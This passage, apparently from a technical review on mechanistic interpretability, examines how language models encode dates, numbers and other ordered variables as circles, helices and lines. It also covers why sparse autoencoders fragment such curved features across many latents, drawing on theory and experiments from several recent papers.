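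Circles also make addition easy to describe, because angles add. On the period-10 circle, 14 is at 144° and 23 is at 108°. Their sum, 252°, is the angle of every number that ends in 7, including 37. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers this way, using the Clock algorithm. They found that a helix for the sum fits the activations at the final token well, though less well in Llama than in the other two models. They could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. The base-10 addition that *Arithmetic in the Wild* found on calendar questions uses the same circles.

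The main evidence for the helix comes from activation patching. The researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. At the best layer:

| What they inserted | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
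| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The linear part of the helix adds little to the circles. The helix still did better than the principal components on numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. But the helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the model probably represents more about a number than the helix captures.

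A linear encoding of numbers is too imprecise to account for GPT-J's accuracy at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the model's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and used it to add. On sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, an R² of 0.997 on the numbers 0 to 99 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Adding two numbers read from the line raises the error to about 2.2, and if the errors are normally distributed, the result rounds to the right whole number only about 18 percent of the time.

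Other papers disagree about which shape dominates. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that numbers are spaced logarithmically, so the gap between 10 and 20 is about as large as the gap between 20 and 40. It explains earlier evidence for a linear scale by noting that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges, so a linear probe can still work. The study skipped a planned search for periodic patterns because smooth scales fitted well enough (R² above 0.68 in every case). *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic structure in every kind of language model it compared, but whether a linear classifier could use that structure to separate numbers depended on the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. Both results could be right, since a representation can follow a smooth overall trend and also contain smaller periodic patterns.

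### Scoring rival shapes

A plot can suggest a circle when a semicircle would fit just as well. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2026) introduced supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), a method for comparing how well different shapes fit the same activations. Each candidate shape is defined by a rule for the distance between two labels, yᵢ and yⱼ. For a line, the distance is |yᵢ − yⱼ|. For a circle, it is the straight-line distance between the labels' points on the circle, so 31 December is next to 1 January. For clusters, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 otherwise.

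SMDS first places the labels in a low-dimensional space so that their distances follow the rule. It then uses regression to find a linear projection W that maps the activations as closely as possible onto those positions. Finally, it computes the stress on activations that it didn't use for fitting:

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance the rule gives, and the sums run over all pairs. A stress of zero means the projected activations have exactly the hypothesised shape.

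Tiblias and colleagues tested seven possible shapes for the encoding in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The prompts described three people and asked, for example, whose workshop would end first.

| Variable | Most common winner | Models where it won |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Time of day | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Duration, from a day to four years | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
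| How often an event recurs | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
| Date of a twentieth-century event | Semicircle | 6 of 8 |
| Calendar date, in a question about seasons | Clusters | 8 of 8 |

The first and last rows use the same kinds of dates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the dates form a circle at the token where they appear, but by the end of a question about seasons they separate into clusters. The shape therefore depends on the task and the position in the text as well as the variable. The semicircle for historical events resembles the arch that Karkada and colleagues derive for ranges with two ends.

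Some of these wins are narrow. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better, and for dates in Llama 3.1 8B the circle scored 2.21 and the semicircle 2.04. The margin was larger for durations, where the logarithmic line scored 2.71 and the runner-up 1.80. But the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have produced the result. SMDS can only rank the shapes it is given. Because it finds the best projection for each shape separately, several shapes can fit the same activations, each using different dimensions.

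To test whether the model relies on these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added noise to them in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in two dimensions reduced its accuracy on dates, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. However, circles also appeared in models that did little better than guessing on the date questions, so a circular representation isn't enough to solve the task.

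### When one dimension is enough

A model can choose the workshop that ends first, or the person who waters the plants most often, by comparing quantities without representing their exact values. Encoding the quantities along a line can be enough for this, and a logarithmic scale lets the line cover both days and years without a huge range.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of a variable and counted the principal components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance among the averages. Table column and bracket nesting depth each needed one component, Python indentation needed two or three, table row needed one to four, and a number's order of magnitude needed four or five.

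The one-dimensional result is more convincing for columns than for brackets, because linear probes identified the column on at least 98 percent of test tokens but the bracket depth on only 53 to 57 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for bracket depths 2 to 10 also had nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 had a different one. The single dimension for brackets may therefore mostly distinguish being inside brackets from being outside them.

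Bassi and Tomar suggest that one dimension is enough when the value is available from the token itself. This explanation is doubtful for brackets, since the same bracket can occur at any depth. The number of values may matter more. Bassi and Tomar's tables had at most nine columns, few enough to fit on a line without much crowding. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at larger tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the column numbers lay on a rippled curve like the one for character counts.

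## Why does a sparsity penalty divide one subspace among many latents?

Ten sparse features cover the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although it needs only six dimensions. Seven latents can likewise cover the weekdays, which lie in a plane. Engels and colleagues attributed such splitting to the sparsity penalty, which discourages two latents from being active at once. Modell and colleagues conjectured that the penalty makes decoder directions trace out a curved feature, and that this causes much of the feature splitting seen in SAEs.

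Even without an SAE, a model can divide one variable among many neurons. In a 2023 note from Anthropic, Chris Olah and Josh Batson pointed to an image model that represents the orientation of curves with about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of angles. Two neurons, one for the sine and one for the cosine, could have carried the same information. For SAEs, a circle is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much the sparsity penalty favors splitting.

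### What a code costs on a circle

Place N latents evenly around a unit circle, with decoder directions of length one and an angle of a = 2π/N between neighbours. Take a point at an angle θ beyond one direction, on the way to the next. The two neighbouring latents rebuild it exactly if their activations are

z₁ = sin(a − θ)/sin a

z₂ = sin θ/sin a

The L1 cost of this code is the sum of the two, which simplifies to

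z₁ + z₂ = cos(θ − a/2)/cos(a/2)

It is 1 for a point on a decoder direction and highest for a point halfway between two. Its average over the circle is (2/a)·tan(a/2).

| Latents | Mean L1 cost | Highest L1 cost | Worst error if only one latent may be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 1.009 | 0.13 |

No other exact code has a smaller L1 norm (total activation). The tips of the decoder directions form the corners of a polygon, and codes with an L1 norm of at most 1 can reconstruct every point in this polygon and none outside it. To reach a point on the circle, you have to enlarge the polygon until its edge touches the point. The enlargement factor is the smallest L1 norm a code for that point can have. A polygon with more corners is rounder and needs less enlargement. The L1 norm can never fall below 1,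 because unit vectors whose coefficients sum to less than 1 can't add up to a unit vector.

Three latents can already represent every point on the circle, so adding more only lowers the sparsity penalty. With N latents, the penalty exceeds 1 by roughly 3.3/N², so doubling N removes about three quarters of the excess.

The weekdays differ slightly because there are only seven points. With latents along u, −u, v and −v, the mean L1 penalty is 1.27 and an average of 1.86 latents are active. One latent per day reduces both numbers to 1, and an eighth would not lower either further. With a continuous variable such as hue, adding latents can always reduce the penalty a little more.

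These figures are for the best possible code for each point, which an SAE's encoder often can't compute. For a point halfway between two days, the seven-latent encoder described earlier gives each neighbour an activation of 0.74 when 0.55 would be correct, so the reconstruction is a third too long. More generally, *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that an encoder's design determines the shape of the regions in which its latents can be active. Each kind of SAE therefore builds in assumptions about how concepts are laid out.

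Trained SAEs still achieve some of the saving. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. In SAEs with more latents, each latent covered a shorter arc and the total loss was slightly lower. The loss could keep falling until dozens of latents covered the circle.

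### How many latents it takes when few can be active

The last column of the table is for a hard limit on the number of active latents instead of a penalty on their activations. If only one latent may be active, the error is largest at points halfway between two neighboring directions, where even the best activation leaves an error of sin(π/N). Getting this error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and getting it below 0.01 takes 315. If two may be active, three latents in total are enough to eliminate the error.

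Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Suppose that a feature occupies d dimensions, that its points have length t, and that at most k latents may be active for it at once, where k is less than d. To rebuild every point with an error of at most ε, the SAE needs at least

N ≥ C·(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

decoder directions, where C is a constant that depends on d, k and how much of the sphere the feature fills.

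The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace with k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of it form a band. The band is thin in d − k directions, so its area is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d − k). There are at most about N^k ways to choose up to k of the N directions. For the resulting bands to cover a patch of the sphere, N^k·(ε/t)^(d − k) must be at least some constant, and solving for N gives the bound.

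For a feature with 16 dimensions, the exponent depends on k as follows:

| Active latents allowed | Exponent | Growth of the bound when the permitted error halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 32,768 times |
| 2 | 7 | 128 times |
| 4 | 3 | 8 times |
| 8 | 1 | 2 times |
| 15 | 0.07 | 1.05 times |

With 16 active latents, the problem disappears: 16 perpendicular directions rebuild every point exactly, or up to 32 if the latents use ReLU.

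The bound describes how quickly the required number of latents grows as the permitted error shrinks, but not how many latents a particular feature needs. It still holds when there is noise and interference from other features, though these count towards the permitted error and so weaken it. Here k is the number of active latents available to one feature. An SAE with 64 active latents per token has to share them among all the features on that token.

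A more serious restriction is that the feature must fill a patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle does this in two dimensions, but the character-count curve, which spans six dimensions, does not. Covering a curve with one active latent at a time takes a number of latents proportional to 1/ε, however many dimensions the curve bends through. The seven weekdays need only seven latents for zero error. The rapid growth in the table therefore applies to variables with a high intrinsic dimension, and most known examples (days, months, years, counts) have an intrinsic dimension of one.

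### Why the L1 penalty favours extra directions

Allowing more active latents removes the geometric need to split a feature, but the L1 penalty still rewards splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for points spread evenly over a whole sphere of radius t in the feature's subspace. They start from an SAE whose decoder directions are a basis, meaning d perpendicular directions that span the subspace, and ask whether one more direction would lower the loss

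½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

when every point gets its best code. As with the single latent discussed earlier, the penalty shrinks each activation. If a point's coordinates are all larger than λ, the best code makes each activation too small by exactly λ. This leaves an error of λ along every basis direction, and these errors add up to a vector of length λ√d that points along the diagonal.

Suppose we add a latent whose decoder direction is that diagonal. Activating it by a small amount s lowers the reconstruction term by about λ√d·s and raises the penalty by λs. When the feature has at least two dimensions, √d is greater than 1, so the new latent reduces the loss even though the basis already spanned the subspace.

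Other directions work too. If the new direction has length one and coordinates c in the basis, the reconstruction term falls by about λ‖c‖₁·s. The sum of the absolute coordinates, ‖c‖₁, is greater than 1 for every direction except the basis directions themselves and their opposites. Averaged over all points, the loss falls by at least

(λ²/2)·(‖c‖₁ − 1)²·P

where P is the share of points whose coordinates have signs matching those of the new direction and are all larger than λ in size. The theorem requires λ to be less than t/√d, since otherwise there are no such points.

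The actual incentive is much larger than this guarantee. In a plane with t = 1 and λ = 0.1, a diagonal latent is guaranteed to lower the loss by about 0.0002, but it actually lowers it by about 0.009. The two differ because the proof keeps the old latents' activations fixed and adds the new one on top. The best code would instead use the new latent together with its nearer neighbour and switch off the other neighbour, as on the circle.

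Suppose an SAE with a fixed number of latents has learned a basis, and its spare latents are exact copies of basis directions. Rotating one copy very slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss, so this compact arrangement isn't even a local minimum.

The theorem does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi say they haven't shown that TopK training must end in fragmentation, but their experiments show that it can. When they trained SAEs with 256 latents on a circle, a sphere and a helix, the latents in the TopK SAEs covered local regions, even though four latents were active on each input and none of the shapes needs more than three dimensions. Neither theorem explains this. Many different dictionaries may reconstruct such a shape about equally well, and the TopK loss may not favour the most compact one.

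### A test with known subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi also varied the number of active latents on synthetic data. Each activation was the sum of four features, drawn from a set of 256, plus a little noise. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions and lay in known subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on about 12 million of these activations. For each feature, they counted how many latents accounted for 90 percent of the SAE's output (measured by squared length) within that feature's subspace.

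| Dimensions of the feature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents used, 64 active | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Latents used, 32 active | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Variance explained, 64 active | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Variance explained, 32 active | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

With 64 active latents, the TopK SAE used about two latents per dimension for features of every size. A basis with one latent for each sign of each direction would also use two per dimension, so this SAE hardly fragmented the features.

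Halving the limit on active latents to 32 barely affected features with up to 12 dimensions, but the latent count for 16-dimensional features rose from 31.8 to 646.8. When latents form a basis, a 16-dimensional feature activates about 16 of them at once, so four such features would need 64. With only 32 available, the largest features were apparently the first to lose their compact codes.

The 647 latents covered the 16-dimensional subspaces poorly, leaving more than half of the variance unexplained. Some of them may even belong to other features and only overlap with the subspaces. So the experiment supports the idea that compact codes fail when too few latents can be active, but it doesn't show the trade-off that the covering bound describes, in which an SAE gains accuracy by using more latents.

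### When a small group can hold the whole subspace

Bhalla and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask when an SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents. They call this capture: the same few latents must rebuild every point on the manifold to within some tolerance. Their theorem says that a manifold in a k-dimensional flat subspace can be captured if three conditions hold:

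1. The dictionary contains k decoder directions that together span exactly that subspace.
2. No two directions in the dictionary are too similar. The highest cosine similarity, ignoring signs, has to be below 1/(2k − 1).
3. The SAE reconstructs points on the manifold with only a small error.

The small group then rebuilds the manifold with an error proportional to the SAE's own.

This is consistent with the results of Dalili and Mahdavi. Their theorem's first condition is that the compact group already exists, and the theorem shows that a good enough method will then pick it out from all the other latents. It doesn't show that training will produce such a group, and the L1 result gives a reason it might not.

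The proof uses orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the SAE's own encoder. This algorithm picks the decoder direction most similar to the activation, subtracts the best fit, and repeats this on what is left, refitting all the chosen directions at each step. A trained encoder has to choose every latent in a single pass.

The second condition is demanding. The limit on similarity is 0.33 for a plane, 0.09 for six dimensions and 0.03 for sixteen. Neighbouring weekday latents have a similarity of 0.62, so an SAE that has learned them fails the condition, even if it also contains a perfect basis for the plane. A ReLU SAE that covers the plane with u, −u, v and −v fails it as well, since opposite directions count as completely similar. (Matching pursuit avoids this problem by allowing negative activations.)

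The condition is hard to meet with a large dictionary, even if its directions are random. By a rough calculation, 32,768 random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream would include a pair with a similarity of about 0.09, so the condition could hold only for variables with up to about five dimensions. SAEs also learn directions that are less evenly spread than random ones.

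Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can fail to capture a manifold. In shattering, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely separate latents, as when each weekday has its own latent. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap heavily, but no small group of latents accounts for the whole manifold.

One experiment tested this idea by training TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sums of four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds came from a collection of 48 that included circles, spheres, tori and helices, and the number of active latents ranged from 3 to 25. Too few active latents led to shattering and too many led to dilution, so the SAEs captured the manifolds best at intermediate values. Raising the limit does not always help, because a TopK SAE has to use its full quota of latents even when fewer would be enough.

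The best number of active latents is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaked at around four active latents, but that the latents formed the cleanest groups, one per manifold, at about 8 to 16. Each manifold occupies between one and four dimensions, so a sum of four manifolds needs about ten active latents on average, which fits the range of 8 to 16 better than the peak at four.

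### How manifolds compete with rare features

So far, extra latents have been free. In a real SAE, a latent that refines one variable is no longer available for another, and Michaud and colleagues model this competition. They adapt a model that Ari Brill proposed in 2024 to explain how neural networks divide their capacity. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ latents, the expected loss is

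p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where Lᵢ(n) is the loss on feature i, when it is present, with n latents. The latents have to add up to the size of the SAE, N. The formula assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that feature absorption violates the first assumption and superposition the second.

An on/off feature needs only one latent, and adding more doesn't lower its loss. If all features were like this, an SAE with N latents would give one to each of the N most common features, and a larger SAE would find rarer ones. With a manifold, the loss can keep falling as latents are added. The next latent goes where it lowers the total loss most, and a slight improvement on a common manifold can lower it more than the first latent for a rare feature.

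To see which effect wins, Michaud and colleagues assume that both quantities follow power laws. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1 + α), and the loss on every feature is proportional to n^−β. A small β means that the benefit of extra latents tails off slowly. The best allocation then gives feature i a number of latents proportional to

i^−(1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N, its number of latents. If β is less than α, the SAE uses most of its latents on the most common manifolds, and the number of features grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features.

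A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which the most common feature was a manifold, all other features were either on or off, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, the SAE learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

A circle would have a much less extreme effect, because its excess L1 penalty falls as 1/N², which corresponds to β = 2. With α = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and the best code for every point, an SAE that has found a million features would use about 900 latents for a circle if it were the most common feature, and about 28 if it were the thousandth most common. Both numbers are far more than a plane needs, but a tiny share of the total.

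Higher-dimensional surfaces are more likely to take up many latents. On a sphere in d dimensions, the same reasoning gives an excess loss that falls as N^(−2/(d − 1)), which is slower than N^(−0.5) when d is greater than five. In experiments, Michaud and colleagues found that an autoencoder could use at least 10,000 latents on a sphere with six to eight dimensions without the loss levelling off, and they measured a β of about 0.05. A curve that bends through many dimensions should behave more like the circle, because two neighbouring latents can still approximate each short stretch of it, but Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure about this case.

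They also leave open whether real SAEs waste most of their latents in this way, since nobody knows the true α or β. Their best estimate of α comes from how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. Ranked from most to least frequent, the latents' firing frequencies follow power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1 + α), so these numbers would make α negative, which would favour finding new features. Firing frequencies are also a poor guide to how common features are if several latents share one feature. A second estimate, which they call "highly speculative", uses how language models improve with size and gives an α between 0.07 and 0.34.

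Their main reason for optimism is that SAEs stopped splitting manifolds when the strength of the feature varied. They trained SAEs on points whose length ranged from 0.5 to 2 instead of being fixed at 1. The loss levelled off at about 2d latents, which suggests that the SAEs had learned a basis with two latents per dimension, one for each sign. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

The encoder's fixed threshold probably explains this. The Tuesday latent described earlier multiplies a dot product by 2.66 and subtracts 1.66, which works only for points of length 1. A Tuesday point of length 0.5 doesn't activate it, while a Monday point of length 2 gives an activation of 1.66 instead of zero. Latents along u, −u, v and −v need no threshold, so they give the right activations at any length.

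However, the calendar features found in language models look more like cones than like circles of varying size around zero. In a cone, the component that all the days share grows with the intensity, so a Tuesday latent can subtract a multiple of that component instead of a constant. Its threshold then scales with the intensity, and one latent per day works at every intensity.

The shared component also makes splitting reduce the L1 penalty by more. If the component is as large as the radius of the circle, separate latents for the shared direction and for u, −u, v and −v have a mean L1 penalty of 2.27 at intensity 1, whereas one latent per day has a penalty of 1.41. Splitting therefore reduces the penalty by 38 percent, compared with 21 percent for the flat circle. Michaud and colleagues did not train SAEs on cones, so their result may not carry over to the calendar features.

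## What do trained sparse autoencoders do with these variables?

In theory, the L1 penalty rewards splitting a variable, but a variable whose strength varies can keep a compact code. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model to see whether, in practice, variables are captured by a small fixed group of latents, shattered into nearly separate ones, or diluted among many that overlap.

In a diluted code for the weekdays, Monday might activate five latents, Tuesday might activate three of those and two others, and the whole week might use twenty. Four latents along u, −u, v and −v would come close to capture, but strictly, capture allows no more latents than the subspace has dimensions, which is two here.

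### A score for capture

Bhalla and colleagues test for capture with restricted R², which measures how well n of an SAE's latents can rebuild a variable on their own. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the activations through the SAE and keep those in which the variable is present.
2. Pick the latent whose decoder direction explains the most variance in the variable's part of the activation. Remove everything along that direction, pick the next latent from what remains, and continue until there are n.
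3. Switch off all other latents and decode.
4. Compare the result, m̂, with the variable's true part of the activation, m, whose average is m̄:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

The SAE has captured the variable if the score is close to 1 when n equals the dimension of the subspace.

They first applied the score to their 48 synthetic manifolds, for which m is known exactly. These are eight shapes in six versions each, rescaled so that none dominates the training loss. This score peaked at around four active latents.

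When fewer latents could be active, different manifolds shared latents. This is unsurprising, since each input was a sum of four manifolds and the lowest limit was three active latents. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering, but it is a different failure from giving each weekday its own latent.

The score also penalises SAEs that use opposed latents. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the weekday plane perfectly with latents along u, −u, v and −v. Once step 2 has picked u, nothing remains along that line for −u to explain, so it picks v next. But the u and v latents are each inactive for about half of the circle, so together they score only about 0.5. So a low score at n = 2 doesn't always mean the SAE has split the variable into local pieces.

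### SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B

For the main experiment, Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs have 32,768 or 65,536 latents and come in five types:

- standard SAEs with an L1 penalty
- JumpReLU
- TopK
- BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens
- Matryoshka, which also trains nested subsets of its latents to work as smaller SAEs

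Every SAE except the standard ones has a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. The analysis includes only the 16 of 25 SAEs that explain more than 85 percent of the variance in the activations.

The variables include weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours. For each one, the researchers filled a template, such as "The date is [year]", with different values and recorded the activation at the last token.

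None of this produced compact capture. Restricted R² rose with the number of latents, then levelled off at a group size "well beyond" the dimension of the variable's subspace. Bhalla and colleagues interpret this as dilution, and say that a diluted group often has about ten times as many latents as the subspace has dimensions. For a circle, which spans two dimensions, that would be about 20 latents.

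However, the curve is an average over all the variables and SAE types, so it can't show whether the seven weekdays behave like a continuous variable such as colour. Some of the extra latents may also represent something other than the variable, such as the time of day, which the weekday prompts also give.

### Years, weekdays and months

A tuning curve shows how strongly one latent responds to each value of a variable. The term comes from neuroscience, where many brain cells respond to a limited range of positions or angles. Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves over 199 years for the top ten latents in each SAE. The responses were smooth, local and overlapping. Most SAEs had latents for the last digit of the year that became active every ten years, and others for the decade, so the latents didn't simply divide the years into consecutive stretches.

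Ten last-digit latents and about 20 decade latents would be enough to identify every year, with only two active at a time. If all years are equally likely, the decade and the last digit are nearly independent. A feature made of these two parts would be separable under Engels and colleagues' definition, so splitting it would be correct.

The tokenizer may be partly responsible for this pattern. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token, which is the last digit itself, while the model has to get the decade from the token before.

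To map where each latent dominates, the researchers sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the weekday activations, ran each point through the SAE and coloured it by its most active latent. Each day had its own region. The regions were separated by angle in TopK SAEs and had flat boundaries in L1 SAEs. *Projecting Assumptions* predicts this kind of difference.

The map shows only the most active latent at each point, so it would be divided into regions even if ten other latents were active everywhere. Although it looks like shattering, it would look much the same if the SAE had diluted the weekdays.

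Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents for months in the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They counted a latent if it was active on at least 20 percent of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1 percent of other tokens. They then noted which latent contributed most at each point around the circle of months. Twelve latents ranked first at some point, but they accounted for only 28 percent of the 77 latents' total activation on month names. If each month had just one latent, twelve latents would account for all of it, so the months look diluted rather than shattered.

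Some of the 77 latents may not encode a position in the year, though. For example, a latent for months in the publication dates of news articles could pass the same test. This SAE also has an average of 285 active latents per token, so many of them could encode overlapping information.

Dalili and Mahdavi found much less redundancy across the SAE as a whole. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions and divided the size of each group by the number of principal components needed to explain 80 percent of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for the Mistral SAE and 2.18 for an SAE trained on GPT-2. Either months are an unusually fragmented variable, or grouping by direction misses many of the latents that belong together.

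### Variables that are active on almost every token

Most tokens are unrelated to weekdays or months, but some variables have a value on nearly every token. Sun and colleagues studied these variables through dense latents, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They found that few dense latents reappear once the dense subspace is removed, both in SAEs with 16,384 latents and in SAEs with 32,768. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

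To measure how often dense latents form opposed pairs, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other one. They multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and kept the highest product for each latent. Two exactly opposite latents score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but they found no such duplicates. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

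Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent in Gemma 2 2B:

| Kind | What it tracks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Which of a text's main ideas is currently active | Steering changes the topic of the model's continuation |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Removing some of them changes how certain the model's predictions are |
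| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Part of speech predicts when it is active, with an AUC of about 0.8 |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

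The mix of dense latents changes with depth. Latents that track sentence and paragraph position are most prominent before layer 10, context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and dense alphabet latents appear only at the end. The six kinds cover less than half of all dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Even if SAEs use an opposed pair for a variable that is always active and many local latents for one that is only occasionally active, frequency is probably not the cause. In the model of SAE scaling by Michaud and colleagues, more common features get more latents, because every improvement helps on more tokens.

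The number of dimensions is a better explanation. When a signed quantity varies along a line, one of the two opposed latents always points in exactly the same direction as the activation, so adding more latents can't reduce the L1 penalty. Splitting lowers the penalty only when the variable has two or more dimensions.

Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku support this explanation. Every token in a line of text has a character count, so the variable is always active there, yet its six-dimensional curve is split among ten local features.

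Sun and colleagues' methods would miss many cases like this. A rank correlation detects responses that rise or fall steadily with position, but a latent that responds only to the middle of a sentence could have a correlation near zero. The 10 percent threshold also excludes variables split among many latents. If N latents cover an always-active variable and two are active at a time, each is active on 2/N of tokens on average, which is below 10 percent when N is greater than 20.

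Dense latents can also be hard to interpret even when they span the right subspace. Because many variables are always active together, combinations of their directions can reconstruct the activations as well as the original directions do. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that individual dense latents may not correspond to the variables the model uses.

### Do different SAEs learn the same latents?

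Researchers have found that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved variables are one reason. Many sets of latents can cover a circle equally well, so the set an SAE learns may depend on its random starting point.

To test this, they matched the latents of different SAEs as closely as possible and measured how well the matched latents agreed. Agreement was weak when they compared decoder directions, only slightly better when they compared activations on random text, and strong when they used only activations from a single variable, such as the weekdays. The SAEs therefore seem to represent the same shape with different latents.

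This comparison was mainly between SAEs of different designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. The explanation also works better for continuous variables. A set of latents covers the colour circle equally well however it is rotated, but in the best code with one latent per weekday, the latents have to point at the seven days. If Bhalla and colleagues are right, latents for colours should vary more between training runs than latents for weekdays.

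### Steering with a single latent

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs in order to change its output. The usual way to steer with an SAE is to clamp one latent to a chosen value. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this often works poorly because it pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it.

The idealised week shows how this could happen. Suppose an SAE has one latent per day and the current token is "Monday". If an experimenter clamps the Thursday latent to 1, the Monday latent is still at 1. The two decoder directions add up to a vector of length 0.45 that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Clamping the Thursday latent to 3 brings the vector within 12 degrees of Thursday, but makes it more than twice as long as any real weekday vector. A clean change to Thursday would also require turning off the Monday latent.

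The evidence on how well SAEs steer is mixed. Bhalla and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which simple baselines outperformed SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which also clamps individual latents, reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Neither result settles whether curved variables make SAEs worse at steering. Testing that would require comparing how well latents for curved variables and latents for one-dimensional variables steer.

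Dense pairs offer a partial comparison, since each pair represents a single line. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B along context-binding pairs and had another language model judge the continuations. For several middle-layer pairs, steering towards one latent reliably moved the continuation towards the idea that latent had marked earlier in the text. Steering with a single latent can therefore work when the variable needs only one dimension.

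### What labels leave out

Interpretability researchers often have a language model read the texts that most activate each latent and then label that latent. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects latents one at a time will find no meaning in them or, worse, misinterpret them.

The first part of this warning seems too strong. Dalili and Mahdavi had a language model write a description of each latent in several GPT-2 SAEs, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the latent. The predictions were right 86 to 88 percent of the time. A latent that fires only on Tuesday is easy to label correctly, but seven such labels don't show that the days form a circle.

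Labels for whole families of concepts are less reliable. Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten families, including weekdays, months, colours and countries, in three kinds of GPT-2 SAE. Feature absorption left all of a family's main latents inactive 25 to 30 percent of the time. Someone using a "weekday" latent to find weekdays could miss many of them.

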